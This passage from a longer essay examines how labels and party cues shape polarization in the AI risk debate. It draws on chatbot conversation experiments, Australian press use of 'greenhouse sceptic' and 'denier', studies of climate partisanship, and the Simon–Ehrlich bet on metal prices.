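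This is encouraging evidence that people still listen to arguments about AI that they don't already accept. But the statements were not attributed to any party or real politician. The same warning might have a different effect if readers knew it came from Trump or one of his opponents. Political scientists call such information a party cue.

Studies of other subjects suggest that party cues could strongly affect opinions about AI. In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which American parties supported an imaginary trade agreement. Participants supported the agreement less when they learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. Researchers could run the same test with mandatory audits of AI models, which many people in both parties might support until they learned which party had proposed them. AI would suit such a test better than trade because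 fewer voters know where the parties stand on it.

Another registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to run until 1 November 2026. Participants think about an identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 between organizations that deal with different effects of AI. The results could show whether the identity people have in mind changes what worries them about AI.

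Party leaders can't always rely on their supporters to follow them. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, describes a survey in which Trump voters in Republican states favoured candidates who would regulate AI companies. The title uses "accelerationism" as the name of something for conservatives to reject. The survey also found that voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with ones by Andreessen. The statements differed in content, so this doesn't show how much the speakers' names would matter.

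### Conversations that defy expectations

People expect members of the other party to disagree with them and members of their own to agree. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested what happens when a conversation defies those expectations. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue that mattered to them, write down their view and discuss it briefly with an AI chatbot. They randomly assigned the chatbot to play a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

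Kim and colleagues measured affective polarization with feeling thermometers for the two parties. The average gap before the conversation was 47.5 points. They compared each group with participants whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them:

- When the chatbot belonged to the other party but agreed, affective polarization was 5.3 points lower, mainly because participants felt warmer towards the other party.
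- When the chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed, it was 3.1 points lower, mainly because participants felt cooler towards their own party.
- When the chatbot belonged to the other party and disagreed, it was 3.0 points lower, but this effect disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

The two surprising conversations also made the parties seem closer on the issue. Participants became less sure that a person's party determined what that person thought, though their own opinions hardly changed.

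Nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered another survey at least four weeks later. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying than talking to an ally who agreed with them, so few might seek them out. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study had no group that went without a conversation. If agreeing with an ally made people more partisan, some of the apparent improvement in the other groups came from the comparison group getting worse.

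The method could suit the AI debate because its labels create similar expectations. Someone who has heard David Sacks called an accelerationist may be surprised to learn that he favours independent audits, and someone who thinks all doomers want to ban AI may be surprised by one who builds it. These surprises depend on what people expect from the label, so removing the speaker's label would also remove the surprise. It may be most useful to keep the label and show that it predicts a person's views less well than people think.

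The experiment didn't offer AI as an issue, and AI camps differ from political parties. Most Americans already know whether they like Democrats or Republicans, but many may have no feelings about accelerationists that a conversation could change. The method seems better suited to people who already belong to a camp, such as regular posters in the Reddit communities. But they might be harder to reach, because they have chosen to spend time where most people agree with them.

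People who distrust AI may not want to discuss it with a chatbot, and may suspect the company behind it of trying to win them over. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that chatbots became less persuasive when people thought them politically biased, and opponents of AI could easily suspect a chatbot of being biased in favour of the technology. Researchers could avoid this problem by using human conversation partners, but would find it harder to keep them to an assigned position.

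The forecasters in the Rosenberg project had something closer to this kind of contact for eight weeks, and like Kim's participants, they mostly kept their opinions. Such conversations are therefore more promising for reducing hostility than for settling how dangerous AI is. To test whether they reduce hostility between AI camps, researchers would have to measure how warmly each camp feels towards the other before the conversations and again several months later.

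## Labels in the disputes over climate change and population growth

American opinion on AI hasn't yet split by party the way opinion on climate change has. People have used labels such as "sceptic" and "alarmist" in the climate dispute since about 1989, long enough to see how labels pass from one group to another. In an older dispute over population growth, newspapers used the terms "doomsters" and "boomsters", which closely resemble today's "doomers" and "boosters".

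### How "sceptic" changed hands

Jaspal, Nerlich and van Vuuren (2015) traced one early climate label, "greenhouse sceptic", in *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press*. The term first appeared in the United States in 1989, but Australian newspapers used it most, accounting for 158 of the 252 items containing it in the news database LexisNexis that were published between October 1989 and April 2013. Jaspal and colleagues closely read about 50 articles from the three years in which Australian use peaked (1990, 1997 and 2006). They noted recurring themes, metaphors and tone, and discussed differing interpretations until they agreed.

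Richard Lindzen, an American meteorologist, doubted predictions of disaster. The magazine *Science* called him an "iconoclast". An Australian newspaper repeated the label and warned readers not to dismiss him as a crank.

The next sceptic in the news was John Daly, a self-taught Australian who had written *The Greenhouse Trap*. The organizers of a 1990 science congress wouldn't let him present a paper, and a senior scientist explained, "He's not a scientist". Daly replied that nobody needed a PhD or an institution to be a scientist. A sympathetic writer asked why so many well-funded scientists wanted to gag "a lone Greenhouse sceptic". The congress excluded Daly to protect its standards, but this also let his supporters present him as a brave outsider.

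Daly's book called climate scientists "False Prophets" and a "Cult of Experts". Jaspal and colleagues argue that such religious metaphors made scientists look like believers and sceptics like the people who saw through them. By 2006 newspapers were using similar language about politicians and businessmen who accepted the science, mostly welcoming the change of mind but describing it as a religious conversion. Rupert Murdoch had "seen the light", the environment minister was a "born-again believer", and the prime minister, John Howard, showed signs of "recanting".

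People now call AI safety a "doomer cult". Writers used the same metaphors against scientists who turned out to be right about warming, which is a reason to give the comparison little weight.

According to Jaspal and colleagues, sceptics began to use their label with pride in 1997, when American and Australian sceptics met at a conference before the Kyoto climate negotiations. The quotations from that year are weak evidence for this. One article described the American politician who chaired the conference as a "self-confessed greenhouse sceptic", but a journalist chose that phrase, and "self-confessed" usually implies a fault.

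The evidence is better for 2006, when the columnist Christopher Pearson complained that others had turned "greenhouse gas sceptics" into "deniers". The word "sceptic" suited Pearson, but politicians were more cautious. Ted Baillieu, who led the Liberal Party in the state of Victoria, rejected the claim that he was a greenhouse sceptic. Australia was in a severe drought and climate change had become one of voters' top five concerns, so the label could lose a politician votes.

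Jaspal and colleagues conclude that labels can inhibit debate and lead to political paralysis. The articles they studied can't show this, because they didn't measure how readers or politicians responded. They also searched only for articles that used a label, so they had no comparison with coverage that described people's views without one. The study is better evidence that a label's meaning can change, and that people given a name by others may later fight to keep it.

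### The dispute over "denier"

Some scientists thought "sceptic" was too kind. The Australian geologist Chris Sharples said in 2006 that sceptics demand evidence before reaching a conclusion, whereas the people being called sceptics ignored it, so he called them "contrarians". Both sides wanted to be called sceptics because scientists admire scepticism.

| Label | Who applied it | How the people it described responded | What changed |
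|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse sceptic | Journalists and scientists, later some sceptics themselves | Some embraced it | By 2006 politicians were avoiding it and scientists were disputing it |
| Contrarian | Scientists who thought "sceptic" undeserved | They preferred "sceptic" | It gave scientists a way to reclaim "sceptic" for themselves |
| Denier | Critics of the sceptics | They objected, often citing Holocaust denial | By 2013 it was overtaking almost every label except "climate sceptic" |
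| Alarmist | Sceptics | Scientists said they were giving a responsible warning | The charge became common in 1990 and outlived "greenhouse sceptic" |

Pearson said that "denier" made sceptics the moral equivalent of anti-Semites. People who defend the word can reply that it only describes someone who denies something. Both have a point, because "deny" has two meanings. Someone who says that humans aren't warming the planet denies it in the plain sense, while someone "in denial" refuses to accept a truth they know or could easily know. Temperature records can show that a person is wrong about warming, but not what that person privately believes.

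In *The fine lines of climate skepticism*, Ellerton, who teaches critical thinking at the University of Queensland, tries to sort people more carefully. He distinguishes sceptics, agnostics and deniers, then divides deniers into the naive, conspiracists and opportunists. He thought *The Guardian*, which called them all "deniers", had a technical case for some of them but not for others. His scheme is fairer than a single label but harder to apply, because a reporter with an hour to write about a politician's speech may be unable to tell a naive denier from an opportunist.

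"Sceptic" can also mislead readers, if it suggests that someone who ignores the evidence has weighed it carefully. A reporter can avoid both problems by writing "she says that humans aren't warming the planet", though this takes a few more words.

In 2015, Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman reviewed academic articles and some online writing about labels in the climate debate. They concluded that words such as "sceptic", "denier" and "alarmist" help to divide people into "us and them", according to Cambridge Network's *Lose the labels in climate change debate*. The Conversation's *Deniers vs alarmists*, a summary of their work, gives the example of a proposal to use "global warming Nazis" for people who say "denier". Howarth and Sharman found that academics add to the problem by inventing new labels and ever finer sub-labels, and they worried that arguing over names distracts people from deciding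 what to do about the climate.

Their most useful observation, which Howarth made to Energy Live News (*Climate change labels confuse the debate*, 2015), is that people in the middle of the spectrum and people who don't engage in the debate have no label. Suppose 10% of the public are alarmed, 10% dismissive and 80% unsure. If newspapers have names only for the first two groups, readers will read about equal numbers of each and may conclude that the country is evenly split. Ellerton's "agnostic" could be a label for the unsure, but it is much less familiar than "denier".

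That would make the public look more divided than it is, whether or not labels actually divide people.

### Labels or party leaders

Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) attributes much of the change to a backlash against Democratic politicians. On this account, Republicans who saw Al Gore on the news learned that the planet was warming, but could be influenced more by learning that Democrats cared about it.

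Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a yearly measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one from 2001. They used automated analysis of news coverage to track possible causes, including messages from each party's leaders. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with those messages, especially the Democratic ones.

A correlation over time can mislead. Democrats probably talk most about the climate when Congress is considering a climate bill, which is also when opponents campaign hardest and reporters discuss the cost. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment with 3,000 Americans that tested party cues directly and further supported their explanation. But an experiment can show that a cue changes people's answers without showing how much of a change over three decades the cue explains.

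According to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), climate change used to be a "hard" issue that seemed to demand technical knowledge, but for many people it is now an "easy" one that prompts a familiar, symbolic reaction. Labels could help make an issue easy in this way, but a voter who already knows what each party thinks doesn't need them.

Others put more of the blame on organized denial. The literature review *Climate change denial skepticism* traces it to conservative organizations and the energy industry in the mid-twentieth century. Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which introduces an exchange about Merkley and Stecula's work, includes the argument that a confident performer with a good story will always persuade people better than a nervous scientist with caveats. In *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, George Marshall replies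 to Merkley and Stecula that people's attitudes also come from their experience, worldview and group identity. These explanations are compatible, because an industry could persuade politicians, who persuade voters, who then put pressure on their neighbours.

There is some evidence for that last step. Wang, of the University of Osaka, and a researcher at the Tinbergen Institute used data from US counties from 1990 to 2024 and found that social pressure shaped opinion on climate change much more than the media did. Their model predicts that if only right-wing news were available, opinion in Democratic counties would move slightly away from it. This fits the idea that people react against messages from the other side.

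The Australian articles hint at whether the labels or the politics came first. Use of "greenhouse sceptic" peaked in 1997, during the argument over Kyoto, and again in 2006, when Gore visited Australia to promote his film and the British government published a major report on the economics of climate change. Politics seems to have prompted the label's use in those years. The 1990 peak is an exception, since Jaspal and colleagues trace it to the *Science* article and Daly's book. This evidence is only suggestive, because counts from Australian newspapers can't be matched with American polls.

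Party leaders are therefore a better-supported cause of climate polarization than labels. Labels may have done more to make the two sides dislike each other, which polls about climate science don't measure. Kennedy, Silva and colleagues (2025) proposed a term for that hostility in *Conceptualizing Affective Climate Polarization*. Researchers would need comparable measurements going back to the 1990s to find out whether the hostility grew as "denier" spread.

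### Doomsters and boomsters

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which warned that population growth would outrun the supply of food and resources. The economist Julian Simon disagreed, arguing that scarcity raises prices, high prices lead people to search for solutions, and the solutions eventually make prices lower than before the shortage (quoted in The Daily Omnivore, *Simon–Ehrlich Wager*, 2013).

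Journalists and participants gave the two camps many names. Afflictor's *He Argues That Population Growth Constitutes Not A Crisis* reprints the opening of John Tierney's 1990 article for *The New York Times Magazine*, which called them "Malthusians", after the economist Thomas Malthus, and "Cornucopians", after the mythical horn of plenty. The article also set "the doomster against the boomster", as quoted in Cooperative Individualism's *Boomsters 1, Doomsters 0*. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows insulted both camps as "eco-freaks and techno-twits". Begley, in *Can More = Better?*, a report from the United Nations population conference in Cairo, sorted people by profession into "sanguine economists" and "doomsaying biologists".

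Tierney also called Ehrlich and Simon "the Cassandra and the Dr. Pangloss of our era". Pangloss is the more hostile name. He is the fool in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that everything is for the best, whereas Cassandra's prophecies were true, though nobody believed her. Taken literally, the comparison favours Ehrlich, even though the article was about how he had just lost a bet.

Simon had challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. With his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at its price on 29 September 1980. If the basket was worth more than $1,000 ten years later, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was worth less, Ehrlich would. Ehrlich could lose no more than $1,000, because a price can't fall below zero,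 but Simon's potential loss was unlimited.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The size of Simon's win depended on the prices used. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) used average prices for each year. On those figures, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by around 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. Ehrlich would still have lost, but he would have owed much less than he paid, since even if tin and tungsten had become free, he would have owed about $400 for them and $40 for copper.

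### Why the bet settled so little

Simon's claim was about the long run, and ten years is a short time in metal markets. Recessions, cartels and wars can move prices without any change in how much metal is in the ground. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, worked out who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. They found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%, and concluded that luck is more useful than skill in any gamble.

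Their result is also weaker than it looks because the 99 periods overlap. A bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951. The data contain only about 11 separate decades. Winning seven of 11 bets would be a similar success rate, and a fair coin tossed 11 times lands heads at least seven times 27% of the time.

The average gain is also misleading, because it favours Ehrlich when prices go up and down without any trend. If a metal's price falls from $100 to $50 in one decade and returns to $100 in the next, he loses 50% on the first bet and gains 100% on the second. His average gain is 25%, although the metal costs the same as when he started.

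Our World in Data judged each metal separately, one decade at a time, and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the bets. For these metals, the long-run record supports Simon's view better than the bet did, because prices have changed little since 1900 even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

But much of Ehrlich's work was about food rather than metal, and the huge famines he predicted didn't come. After losing the bet, he said that it didn't mean anything and that he worried most about the planet's declining ability to absorb the damage people do to it. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports that all is going well as he passes the tenth floor.

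The comparison is a fair warning against trusting a short run of good news. It can also excuse any failed prediction, since a believer can always say that the disaster is still to come. To make it testable, Ehrlich needed to say what people should expect to see before the disaster.

Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon 15 bets of $1,000 each on trends that they expected to get worse over ten years. Their predictions included more carbon dioxide in the air, less cropland per person and more deaths from AIDS. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* points out that these predictions were mild compared with Ehrlich's earlier ones. He had once said he would take even money that England wouldn't exist in the year 2000.

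Simon refused the bets. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his challengers wanted to bet on the condition of the track. By a later count, he would have lost 11 of the 15.

So each man would probably have won on measures he chose himself. Simon cared about how well people lived, and Ehrlich about the condition of the planet. People could get richer while forests shrank, at least for a while. The two men were partly answering different questions, though the labels "doomster" and "boomster" suggest that they gave opposite answers to the same one.

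The labels remained in use after the bet. Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, and Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, recalled that detractors had called him a "prophet of doom". On 3 December Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a scientific journal's tribute that had called him a "visionary". Demsas objected partly to his policies, including his support for pressing India to sterilize men who had had what he considered enough children. That objection is serious, but it doesn't depend on his forecasts, because forced sterilization would have been wrong even if the famines had come. "Wrong about everything" is also inaccurate, given the 11 trends.

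### What carries over to AI

The AI dispute today has more in common with the climate dispute of 1990 than with that of 2006. In 1990 the president of the congress that excluded Daly said that if scientists gave a warning and the greenhouse effect turned out to be mild, people would mock them, but if they kept quiet and it was severe, everyone would have lost ten years. An Australian journalist argued that denying a problem was far worse than exaggerating it. People who warn about AI often reason the same way. Ehrlich's support for forced sterilization shows that exaggerated warnings can also do great harm, so which error is worse depends on what people would do in response.

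Climate scientists escaped that dilemma by collecting evidence. Thermometer records go back more than a century, and researchers who reviewed published papers or surveyed climate scientists found well over 90% agreement that people are warming the planet. This made it reasonable to say that someone who rejected human-caused warming was denying an established finding.

There is no such finding about extinction from AI, so "denier" is a poor name for someone who thinks the risk is tiny. It would better fit someone who claimed that AI had hardly improved since 2019, because anyone can check that claim against the record.

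Party cues are the part of the climate dispute most likely to recur in the debate over AI. If Merkley and Stecula are right, Republicans could become less worried about AI because Democrats are warning about it, even if no Republican leader tells them to relax. David Sacks's claim that former Biden officials belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" could have that effect, more by linking the warnings to Democrats than by using the word "doomer".

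A bet like Simon's would settle even less about AI. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but a sceptic can pay a worried person in advance. Suppose the worried person puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at 20% and the sceptic puts it at 0.1%. The sceptic pays $100 now, and the worried person repays a larger sum in 2040 if humanity has survived. Ignoring interest, both would expect to gain from any repayment between about $100.10 and $125.

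But the result would teach observers very little, because both people expect humanity to survive until 2040. Survival is only 1.25 times as likely on the sceptic's view (0.999 divided by 0.8), so an observer who started out thinking the two were equally likely to be right should move only from 50% to about 56% in the sceptic's favour. Bets on AI's abilities would give clearer results sooner, but like metal prices, those abilities are only loosely connected to the question people care about.

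Distrust of industry gave people a reason to take climate warnings more seriously, but it can lead them to dismiss warnings about AI. In 1997 the publisher of Ross Gelbspan's book *The Heat Is On* said that oil and coal interests were paying scientists to pose as greenhouse sceptics. With AI, Amodei and other company heads give some of the loudest warnings, so someone who thinks AI companies lie to make money may decide that the danger is another sales pitch.
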